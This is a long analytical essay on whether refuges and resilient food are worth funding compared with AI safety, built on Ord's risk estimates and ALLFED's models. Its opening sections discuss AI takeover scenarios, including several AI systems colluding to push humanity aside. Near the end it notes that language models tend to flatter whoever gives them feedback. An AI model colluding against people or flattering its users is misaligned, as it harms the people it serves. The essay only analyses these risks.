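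In the 75% of takeovers that do not end in extinction, humanity survives without a refuge. Greenblatt mentions an odd possibility in which an AI boils the oceans and destroys the rest of the living world but keeps some people alive in a shelter. The AI would have built that shelter. The people inside would depend on the AI for air and food, and humanity would not have recovered.

Greenblatt and Christiano say that the number of deaths makes little difference to how much they worry about AI. Christiano thinks billions of deaths are unacceptable whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent civilisation. Another commenter under the same post objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. To people with those priorities, shelters might have some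 value even under AI rule. A 35% death rate today would mean nearly three billion deaths, and a shelter might save some people who would otherwise die in the fighting. This old argument for civil defence would apply even if humanity never regained control.

### Would any AI become that powerful?

The last three premises all describe an AI that has already won. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler points out that the book's central argument assumes someone builds a superintelligence, so it does not apply if progress slows down before then. The reviewer for the magazine The Argument agrees that an AI smarter than any human, with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to live happily, would mean "game over", but is much less satisfied with how the book defends its other assumptions.

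Cappelen and colleagues set out four ways in which humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happened, the AI's goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals. All four rely on preventing a catastrophe rather than sheltering from one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that scientific barriers would hold for thousands of years. They also argue that AI may not need to be superintelligent to destroy humanity, because millions of systems at roughly human level, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could be enough.

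One commenter under Soares's post expects AI's growth to level off, as other growth has, because of regulation and limited energy, materials, money and public acceptance. Another says that Soares assumes a single AI will be in charge of the world, and that this is unlikely if several groups develop AI at a similar pace. A third replies that several AI systems could still agree to push people aside, much as colonial powers fought one another while conquering other peoples.

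Whether one AI gets far ahead depends on how growth changes as AI improves. Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. An AI that starts 10% ahead of a rival stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's ability x grows at a rate of k × x². Starting from x₀, its ability after time t is

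x₀ ÷ (1 − k × x₀ × t)

By the time the rival's capability has grown tenfold, the leader's has grown a hundredfold, and the leader is eleven times as capable as its rival. No real system could follow this curve for long, because it reaches infinity in a finite time. Buterin's worst case is a single sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, whose discoverer could make all the other improvements before anyone else and take over.

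If no AI ever gets so far ahead, people and other AI systems might be able to stop one that tried to take over. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that the first AI to try to kill everyone may be too weak to succeed. Its attempt might still kill billions of people if it involved an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war. The survivors would then need isolation, clean air and food, just as they would if people had caused the disaster, and no AI would be in control to stop them from rebuilding.

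## How does the value of a refuge depend on who would survive without it?

How much a refuge improves humanity's long-term prospects depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how likely it is that humanity would never recover, and how much the refuge would improve the chance of recovery. If people elsewhere would survive and rebuild anyway, even a perfect refuge adds very little. A simple formula lets us compare nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

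### The long-term benefit of a measure

Let p be the chance that a catastrophe happens and q its non-recovery probability. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, p covers the first two layers of defence and q the third. With no preparation, the chance that the hazard causes an existential catastrophe is p × q. If a measure removes a share r of that loss, q falls to q × (1 − r), and the chance of an existential catastrophe falls by

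p × q − p × q × (1 − r) = p × q × r

A refuge or food programme may help against several hazards, so its total benefit is the sum of p × q × r over all of them. Dividing this by the cost gives the benefit per dollar. The sum is too high, because a future can be lost only once, but the error is small when the risks are small.

Since r can't be more than 1, no measure can reduce the risk from a hazard by more than p × q, and other measures lower that limit. Shulman and Thornley give an example in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%, and halving either factor removes half a percentage point. After the first factor is halved, halving the second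 removes only a quarter of a point. In the same way, a treaty that made nuclear war less likely would make a refuge less valuable.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures for p × q come from the 2020 book *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Gain from removing a tenth (percentage points) | Gain from removing a thousandth |
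|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.33 | 0.0033 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

Ord explained how he reached these numbers in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He combined a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war (p) with a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential (q).

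For AI, he multiplies a 50% chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 20% includes the chance that things go wrong in the first place, so it isn't the probability that humanity fails to recover. If the catastrophe is an AI takeover, p is about 10% and q is close to 1.

### The double effect of the survivor asymmetry

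The survivor asymmetry makes r almost zero for AI, because a refuge would not help people regain control of the world, and makes q small for nuclear war, because enough people would survive and rebuild without a refuge. On Ord's figures, a refuge that guaranteed recovery from every nuclear war would lower existential risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the same as removing a hundredth of the risk from AI. A refuge that removed a tenth of the nuclear risk would lower existential risk by 0.01 points, the same as removing a thousandth of the AI risk.

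Anyone who ranks AI far above nuclear war because survivors of a war would rebuild must also accept that helping those survivors rebuild adds little in the long term. That undercuts the view that refuges are a poor investment against AI but a good one against nuclear war, because it treats recovery as almost certain when comparing the hazards but doubtful when arguing for a refuge.

Preventing every full-scale nuclear war this century would also gain only 0.1 points by this measure, though it would save billions of lives. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a government concerned mainly with existential risk would spend somewhat less on nuclear risk, and more on AI and pandemics, than a government trying to save lives in the near future.

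A small benefit can still be worth buying if it is cheap. Suppose spending $100 million on preparation removes a tenth of the nuclear risk. Spending the same amount on AI safety would have to remove a thousandth of the AI risk to do as much good in the long term. We can't tell from Ord's estimates whether it would, because he estimated the size of each risk and not how much an extra dollar would reduce it.

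Engineered pandemics look like a much better reason than nuclear war to build a refuge. Removing a tenth of the risk Ord estimates from engineered pandemics would gain 33 times as much as removing a tenth of the nuclear risk. He rates engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, mainly because someone might design a pathogen to kill everyone.

But the asymmetry is also meant to cover pandemics. Beckstead expects isolated groups to survive almost any pandemic, and if he is right, Ord's estimate is too high. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. The median answers were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. These suggest a q of about 20%. If q were 2%, as in Ord's estimate for nuclear war, removing a tenth of the risk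 would gain 0.02 points instead of 0.33.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. He puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, so it could be anywhere from 11 to 900 times as large. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA finds even this margin surprisingly narrow and points out that Ord doesn't define exactly what his AI estimate covers. If it includes AI systems that upset nuclear deterrence and start a war, for example, there could be survivors, and r for that part of the risk would be well above zero.

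### If recovery is much less likely

Ord chose a low q for nuclear war partly because scientists now working on nuclear winter don't suggest it could kill everyone. He also finds it hard to see why industrial society would end in New Zealand, which is an unlikely target and could catch a lot of fish. Even if civilisation disappeared everywhere, he thinks people would probably develop it again, because it arose independently more than five times.

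The 2% mainly covers dangers that nobody has thought of and the possibility of much larger arsenals. The world had nuclear weapons for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, so scientists may have missed something else.

Ord considers a collapse so severe that no civilisation is left anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. Other researchers worry more about a fall to a pre-industrial level, which could happen after a less destructive war. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%, and that there is very little information on which to base an estimate.

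*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses two estimates of how much of humanity's long-term potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy. One, based partly on a survey of catastrophe researchers, ranges from 1% to 90%, with a midpoint of about 9.5%. The other, Sandberg's own, ranges from 5% to 10%, with a midpoint of about 7%. Both midpoints are several times Ord's 2%, but they cover more than permanent collapse. They also include the possibility that a war would lead to worse values, which a later AI might then make permanent.

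The table keeps the chance of war at 5% and assumes that a measure removes a tenth of the loss.

| Non-recovery probability (q) | Existential risk from nuclear war | Gain (percentage points) | Equivalent share of Ord's AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2% (Ord) | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 1 in 200 |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.45 | 1 in 22 |

In the last row, nuclear war is almost half as dangerous as AI, and removing a tenth of the nuclear risk gains more than removing a tenth of the pandemic risk Ord estimates. The first and last rows differ by a factor of 900, entirely because of disagreement about recovery. Someone who expects survivors not to recover has a much stronger reason to pay for refuges and resilient food, but also a stronger reason to worry about nuclear war.

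Anyone who increases q should also ask whether r should change. The obstacles to recovery that Denkenberger and colleagues list include a less stable climate, a lasting loss of trust, and the depleted fuels that worry Jebari. A refuge could preserve skills and tools, but it couldn't replace coal that had already been used. If q is high because of depleted resources, r may therefore be low for a refuge. Resilient food might still do well, because it could keep industrial society from collapsing, and then nobody would have to rebuild it with the resources that remained.

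About four years after his book came out, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, which raises p. He also expected arsenals to grow, which could raise q. His estimate had been low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. If p and q both doubled, the existential risk from nuclear war would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, still a small fraction of his estimate for AI.

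### Survivors would still face AI

The formula treats recovery from a nuclear war as if it secured the whole of humanity's future. In fact, a society that recovered would probably build powerful AI eventually and face the same danger as before. If a is the chance that AI later causes an existential catastrophe, the benefit of the measure falls to

p × q × r × (1 − a)

With Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk, this correction only lowers the gain from removing a tenth of the nuclear risk from 0.01 to 0.009 percentage points. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is instead 90%, the gain is only 0.001 points. Pessimism about AI therefore lowers the estimated value of refuges even against nuclear war, unless the survivors would handle AI better than people are likely to now.

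They might also handle it worse. A nuclear war that humanity survives could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by leaving governments hostile, poor or dictatorial. Ord calls this a risk factor. He thinks war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, at least ten times his estimate for nuclear war itself. Not all of that added risk comes from nuclear weapons, but a calculation limited to their direct effects can miss a lot.

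Suppose a nuclear war raised the later AI risk from 10% to 15%. With a 5% chance of war, this would add 0.25 percentage points to existential risk (5% of 5 points), more than the 0.1 points from the war itself. If resilient food prevented a tenth of this extra risk by keeping governments and trade working, it would reduce existential risk by 0.025 points, two and a half times as much as it would by making recovery more likely.

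A refuge for 150 people would make little difference to how several billion survivors governed themselves, so this benefit comes mostly from measures that protect whole societies. But nobody has measured how a nuclear war would affect later AI risk, and a war could even reduce that risk. If it destroyed chip factories, it might delay powerful AI and give people more time to make it safe.

### If powerful AI comes soon

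A refuge or food plan is useful only if the catastrophe happens while people still need it, and powerful AI could end that need. An AI aligned with human interests might prevent nuclear war or feed people after one, while an AI takeover would leave no human society to prepare.

If the chance of nuclear war is h a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

At 0.5% a year, the cumulative probability is about 2.5% over five years and 9.5% over twenty. A measure that stops mattering after five years therefore has about a quarter of the value of one that matters for twenty. With q at 2% and r at a tenth, the gain falls from 0.019 to 0.005 percentage points.

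The 0.5% annual risk is on the high side. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate of 0.02–0.5% a year for a war between the United States and Russia that starts from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and another of 0.38% a year for any nuclear war between them. A constant risk of 0.5% a year would come to 39% over a century, far above Ord's 5% for a full-scale war. His figure works out to about 0.05% a year, or 0.26% over five years and 1% over twenty. A lower risk makes the measure less valuable, but the five-year figure is still about a quarter of the twenty-year one.

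Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so a fixed deadline is a simplification. If AI has a constant chance k of arriving each year, the chance that a nuclear war comes first is roughly h ÷ (h + k). If h is 0.5% and the average wait for AI is ten years (k = 10%), this chance is about 4.8%. If the average wait is twenty years (k = 5%), it is about 9%.

Short AI timelines reduce the value of slow projects most. If AI is five years away, a food plan that takes three years to complete would be ready for only the last two, and the chance of war in those two years is about 1%. If AI were twenty years away, the plan would be ready for seventeen years, in which the chance of war is about 8%. If AI may come soon, it makes sense to write emergency plans and test the simplest foods before starting anything that will take a decade.

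In a comment under *Near term focus robustness and flow through effects*, a researcher who worked on a study comparing alternative foods with AI safety wrote that he looked only about twenty years ahead, partly because nuclear war would threaten humanity for fewer years if AI came soon. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that planning and research on resilient food would stay useful for 5–50 years in one of their models and 30–150 years in the other. A figure as high as 150 years is hard to reconcile with the view that powerful AI will probably arrive within a few decades.

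*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that AI is not a reason to give up other work. Even if AI solved a problem in five years, the benefits until then would still count, and powerful AI may arrive slowly and unevenly. One reader suggested a more moderate claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by perhaps 50–90% without making it useless. The drop from twenty years to five is about 74%, which is within that range.

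Another reader pointed out that AI could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely before it ends the period in question. If AI doubled the risk of war to 1% a year but left only ten years, the chance of war over those ten years would be 9.6%, about the same as over twenty years at 0.5% a year. So short timelines reduce the value of a refuge or food programme only if the remaining years aren't much more dangerous than the present.

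### The value for people alive now

The number of lives a measure would save does not depend on q. If a nuclear war starved billions of people and the rest rebuilt within a century, q would be low, but the deaths would be just as bad for those who died. In the formula, the number of people the measure would save replaces q × r.

Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people. Ord's 5% chance of such a war per century is about 0.5% per decade. If resilient food prevented a tenth of the deaths, it would save about 2.5 million lives in expectation over the next ten years, almost all of them people alive today. That figure would be the same whether q were 0.1% or 90%. Shulman thinks nuclear winter is less likely than some of the estimates they cite suggest, but he and Thornley still expect a war between the United States and Russia to kill billions.

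A refuge for 150 people would save less than one life in expectation over the same decade, even if all its residents would otherwise have died. Resilient food would save more than a million times as many people alive now, although the two can look similar when the only question is whether humanity recovers.

The objections about AI also weaken this benefit less. A shorter period still reduces it, but someone saved from starvation next year has gained something even if AI causes a catastrophe ten years later. The case for resilient food therefore doesn't require a high q or any premise about how long humanity will last.

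### What governments should pay

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they set road safety or pollution rules. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes and argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing them, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

They first combine Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe this century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population of fewer than nine billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

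They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test even if only those people's interests count.

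The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and the result depends on it. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points, or 0.08 counting only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they list is for preventing pandemics, so the total is little help in judging whether each nuclear or AI measure would pass separately. Resilient food isn't on their list. On the rough numbers above, it would do well if it worked, because most of its benefit comes from saving lives soon.

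Refuges do badly on the same test. Jebari's refuge would cost more than $13 million per resident, while the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life is $11.8 million. It would fail the test even if the catastrophe were certain and every resident would otherwise die. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", meaning that they do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects.

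But they think governments could pay for refuges, because cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. This has some precedent, since the US Department of Justice once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. One year's spending would build five to sixteen of the bunkers that Snyder-Beattie and Alley priced at $100–300 million each, not counting running costs.

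Shulman and Thornley don't show that people would pay this. In the survey they cite, respondents made a moral judgement and weren't asked about money. The share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the question drew attention to the long-term future, and to 77% when it also described that future as much better than the present.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that people who care most about the distant future should accept the limit set by what their fellow citizens would pay. A government that put existential risk above everything else might cut pensions and medical care to build large underground colonies, permanently isolated from the world. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to. They expect the first refuges to bring most of the benefit anyway, so spending far more would reduce existential risk only slightly further.

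## What have the published cost-effectiveness estimates found?

In the most detailed published comparison, a 2022 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that a dollar spent on resilient food would probably protect more of humanity's long-term potential than a dollar spent on AI safety research. Their confidence was 84–98% in one model and 93–99% in the other, depending on how much people had already spent on resilient food. Later estimates from outside ALLFED are much less favourable to resilient food.

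### The two models

Both models use Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers gave each input a range instead of a single number. A computer picked a random value from each range, calculated the result, and repeated this 32,000 times. A confidence of 84% means food was more cost-effective in 84% of the runs. That figure doesn't account for possible mistakes in the ranges or the model's structure, which the authors say make them considerably less sure.

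The two models have the same structure but different inputs. Denkenberger chose some of the inputs for one model and took the rest from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, a co-author then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the inputs for the other model. The table gives the averages.

| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
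| Years the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

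Both models use the same estimate for AI safety, adapted from unpublished work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project. Its average inputs imply about a 5.4% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimate also assumes that about 500 safety researchers will be at work by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling all AI safety work would prevent only 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and attracts others, for a total of 2.3 extra researchers. The comparison is with AI safety spending beyond the first $3 billion.

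The 3% figure matters as much as any assumption about food. If doubling the work prevented 30% of AI catastrophes instead, every ratio in the next table would be a tenth as large. Denkenberger and colleagues did not test how changing the AI inputs would affect their results.

| Money spent on resilient food | Survey model: value relative to AI safety | Confidence | Sandberg's model: value relative to AI safety | Confidence |
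|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The ratios decrease down the table because the authors assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of total spending buys the same extra benefit. The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The top row is based on prior spending of under $1 million, but according to EA Forum's *ALLFED* page, one funder alone had given the organisation nearly $1.3 million by June 2022. Denkenberger has since agreed that the top row is out of date. The other two rows are a better guide to whether the whole programme is worth funding.

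The paper also compares the cost of saving a life in the present generation. Its AI model implies $16 to $12,000 for AI safety. For resilient food, the authors cite an earlier estimate of $0.20 to $400, which covers only 10% falls in food production. They give $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell assessed. On these numbers, both causes deserve more money even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

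### Where the large ratios come from

ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were among the paper's authors. The authors acknowledge that this could have biased the answers, as could the survey's wording, which presupposed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help.

ALLFED, which Denkenberger co-founded, has an obvious interest in the result because it would probably receive much of any new money for resilient food. In its summary of the paper, ALLFED concludes that resilient food should be a top priority, and it directs potential donors to its cost-effectiveness estimates. There are some safeguards: the paper was peer reviewed, two of its four authors had also published on AI safety, and the AI model came from outside ALLFED. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which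 supports work on both causes, helped pay for the study. Still, the inputs most favourable to ALLFED need the closest scrutiny.

One of these is the loss of long-term potential in a nuclear war, for which the survey average is 42%, six times Sandberg's 7%. Both estimates include the chance of permanent collapse, of worse values and of further catastrophes. Denkenberger had added the last two to the model in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*.

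The survey's figure for smaller food crises is harder to defend. One example in the survey was an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. On average, respondents thought a crisis of this size would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, more than 400 times Sandberg's figure. That seems very high for something the authors expect about three times a century, even though a food crisis today could set off a nuclear war, which was impossible in 1816. In the survey model, these smaller crises account for at least as much of the benefit of resilient food as nuclear war does.

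The survey averages imply that food crises and nuclear war destroy about 0.64% of humanity's potential each year (3% × 13% + 0.6% × 42%). At that rate, the loss over a century would be 47%. But in the AI half of the same model, total existential risk from all causes over the next hundred years averages 16%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 47% includes partial losses, but it is difficult to believe both.

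Denkenberger and colleagues call their conclusion robust because reversing it took three pessimistic inputs in the survey model and five in Sandberg's. But they tested each input only within its own range, and none of the combinations they report changes the loss from nuclear war. Changing that loss would have made little difference in Sandberg's model, because his range for it is only 5% to 10%, well away from Ord's estimates.

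### Sandberg's model with Ord's figures

Sandberg's estimate of 0.5% a year implies about a 39% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over the same period. If both are right, such a war would destroy only about 0.25% of humanity's long-term potential (0.1% ÷ 39%).

This is 28 times less than Sandberg's 7%, so the average ratio in his model falls from 10 to about 0.4. AI safety would then be almost three times as cost-effective as resilient food. Ord also puts the risk from AI at 10%, nearly twice the model's 5.4%, which lowers the ratio to about 0.2. Including smaller food crises, omitted here, would add at most about 0.1 to the ratio.

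The answer hardly depends on how Ord's 0.1% is split between the chance of war and the damage. With his own figures, a 5% chance per century and a 2% loss, the ratio is about 0.3 before any change to the AI risk.

The published ratio of 10 is a bigger problem, because it is hard to reproduce. Multiplying Sandberg's average inputs gives a benefit of about 0.5% of humanity's potential for $40 million:

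0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20% ≈ 0.5%

The average inputs imply that spending $40 million on AI safety buys about 0.007%, which makes resilient food about 75 times as cost-effective rather than the published 10 times. The gap may arise because the published ratio divides one average by another, and a few random runs in which AI safety does extremely well could greatly raise its average.

Ord's nuclear figure lowers a starting ratio of 75 to about 2.7, and adding his AI figure lowers it to about 1.5. On Ord's estimates, resilient food could therefore be somewhat better or worse than AI safety, depending on which starting ratio is right. Either way, it loses most of its large advantage, which depends on nuclear war doing much more lasting damage than Ord expects.

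### What the reviewers said

Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, gave the paper overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The reviewer who gave it 40 praised much of the scholarship but thought two of the problems could reverse the conclusion.

The reviewer also noted the absence of any discounting. Economists usually count a benefit in fifty years for less than the same benefit today. Many philosophers reject this for wellbeing, but the reviewer pointed out that there are other reasons to discount, especially for costs. The authors replied that adding discounting would be valuable future work. At the 7% a year that Shulman and Thornley use, almost nothing that happens after this century would count, so the comparison would depend on lives saved in the next few decades.

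The other was the cost. The reviewer thought it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and noted the paper seemed to assume that supply chains would survive. The authors replied that their figure covered only research and planning before the catastrophe, but they agreed it was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were ten times higher, the average ratios would fall from 20 and 10 to 2 and 1.

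The same reviewer objected that the paper compares resilient food only with AI safety and never with doing nothing. A ratio of 10 could mean that resilient food is excellent value or that AI safety is very poor value. If both did harm, the comparison could still favor whichever did less. The authors replied that they had wanted to attract money to resilient food, not to take it from AI safety, and they also compared absolute reductions in risk. By one estimate, the last $1 billion that Open Philanthropy expected to spend would reduce existential risk by 0.0005 percentage points. Their median estimate for resilient food was a reduction of 5 percentage points per $1 billion, or 10,000 times as much.

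That reply makes the reviewer's concern more serious. At 5 percentage points per $1 billion, a $100 million food programme would protect 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential, which is five times the entire existential risk that Ord assigns to nuclear war.

The reviewer also described Sandberg's model as a survey of one person, a co-author. The authors said that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs, but admitted that people in such a small field may all start from the same few early estimates. Another reviewer asked whether the nuclear and AI halves of the model were independent. The authors accept that they are not, because a war could destroy chip factories and militaries may put AI into nuclear command systems.

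### Could a food backup encourage larger arsenals?

If people knew that they could survive a nuclear winter, governments might worry less about causing one. Denkenberger and colleagues include this moral hazard in both models. They doubt that leaders deciding whether to launch would think much about famine in other countries, so they concentrate on the size of arsenals.

Their evidence on moral hazard comes from the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he had reduced the Soviet arsenal. Those studies raised the expected number of deaths from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase the authors put at about 1,000%. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, but the authors estimate that this reduced potential damage by only about 10%, because the weapons removed would have hit less populated places. They divide the 10% reduction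 by the 1,000% increase to get 0.01, and conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient food. The survey model uses an average of 4%. Sandberg's uses 0.4%, partly because the Soviet Union was running out of money, which gave it another reason to cut its arsenal.

The same history can support a larger number. If fear of nuclear winter led governments to give up 10% of their potential damage, then removing that fear might lead them to restore it. Suppose preparation prevents a share r of the long-term loss, but the damage or the likelihood of war rises by a share x. Preparation then has no net benefit when

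(1 + x) × (1 − r) = 1, or x = r ÷ (1 − r)

With Sandberg's r of 20%, war would have to become 25% more likely or more damaging to cancel the benefit. Restoring the lost 10% would raise damage by about 11%. If the long-term loss rose in proportion, preparation would reduce it by 11% instead of 20%, so moral hazard would cancel almost half the benefit. This is close to a worst case, because it attributes the whole reduction in arsenals to nuclear winter and assumes governments trust resilient food completely. But it suggests 1% is too low to be a safe assumption.

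The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes for donors, identifies two ways that preparing for nuclear winter could raise the risk of nuclear war. It could make a country less reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and rivals could mistake it for a plan to fight a war. CEARCH thinks neither risk is likely to apply to broader food security policies. Governments could therefore reduce the danger by using much the same measures to prepare for volcanic eruptions and crop failures in general. Preparing openly and sharing the methods with rivals would also help.

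### Estimates from outside ALLFED

CEARCH estimated that spending $1 million on persuading governments to prepare would prevent 6,000 deaths in expectation, or about $170 per death prevented, without counting effects on humanity's distant future. It considers this around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity that GiveWell recommends. The result depends on how governments would respond. Policy experts told CEARCH that two people working for five years would have about a 25% chance of achieving a major policy change in one country.

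CEARCH and ALLFED disagree about how much of the danger comes from nuclear war. CEARCH puts the chance of at least 1 °C of cooling over land at about 1 in 400 a year, mostly from volcanoes, and expects most of the harm to come from cooling of 1–4 °C. It argues that trade, rationing and feeding fewer crops to animals would matter more than new foods in such cases, so it recommends policy work over further research on resilient food. ALLFED replied that CEARCH had underestimated the risk of nuclear war, the number of weapons countries would use and the amount of soot those weapons would produce. It also argued that policy work depends on research.

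The soot estimate matters most in their dispute. In CEARCH's model, a quarter of nuclear wars with at least 100 detonations cause more than 0.66 °C of cooling. Counting only wars with over 1,000 detonations raises that figure to 1.24 °C, while using soot estimates closer to those of Toon and colleagues raises it to 3 °C. Better evidence about how cities burn would therefore do more to resolve the dispute than better forecasts of how many weapons countries would use.

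Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, by Marie Buhl, is the outside estimate most comparable to ALLFED's long-term one. Buhl considered a $10–100 million series of pilot projects to show that producers could expand resilient food production quickly. She estimated that it would cost about $260 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, and called this roughly 100 times less optimistic than ALLFED's figures. She put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.18%, close to Ord's estimate.

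Buhl had no background in natural science and spent only 15 to 20 hours on the analysis, including revisions after comments from ALLFED staff. Her 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and the model sometimes gave negative results. At $260 million per 0.01 points, the project met the looser of Rethink Priorities' two 2022 standards ($500 million) but not the stricter one ($100 million). It also looked about ten times less cost-effective than better protective equipment against pandemics, which she had assessed earlier. She thought someone should probably run the pilots, but advised Rethink Priorities not to start an organisation to do so.

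Vasco Grilo, who has written many cost-effectiveness estimates on the EA Forum, thinks extinction is far less likely. In a comment on CEARCH's report, he put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a figure about 600,000 times higher. If Grilo is right, the risk of extinction is no reason to prepare for nuclear war. But no model of war, climate and survival is reliable enough to support a number that small.

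Under Buhl's post, Grilo estimated that preventing food shocks worldwide until 2100 would raise the value of the future by about 0.38 percentage points, with a range of a 0.74-point loss to a 2.01-point gain. He also calculated that feeding a single country would do harm for 59 of the 145 countries he examined. He reasons that a country spared from famine keeps more of its economy and influence, which he assumes is bad if the country scores poorly on measures of social and economic development. He admits that this is very uncertain. It is also a weak reason to let people starve, because the deaths are certain, while the effect of a country's influence on the distant future is a guess.

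Only rough calculations exist for bunkers. In one, Grilo assumed that a refuge would cost about $400 million, including running costs, and halve the risk of extinction from pandemics between 2031 and 2050. Using the superforecasters' estimate of that risk, 0.01% by 2100, he found a cost of about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century, the figure would be about $12 million, roughly 250 times lower. Halving the risk is also a generous assumption if isolated groups would survive without the refuge.

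### Shorter timelines and larger budgets

The 2022 comparison assumed that AI safety would receive about $3 billion in total and that powerful AI might be decades away. Both assumptions came up in July 2026 in the discussion under *Introducing Impact List*, which announced a website that ranks wealthy donors by the estimated good their donations do. The site's creator, Elliot Olds, asked two language models to assess ALLFED, and Denkenberger responded to their estimates.

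To estimate ALLFED's long-term effect, the language models started from Buhl's estimate and assumed that removing the same amount of risk by donating to ALLFED would cost three times as much as through Buhl's programme. The factor of three was a judgement, not based on new data. Denkenberger objected that ALLFED had received little money and now had cheaper pilot projects, so its next dollar should do more good than a dollar spent on Buhl's programme. Olds himself warned that language models tend to agree with whoever is giving them feedback, which would make a fully automated version easy to exploit.

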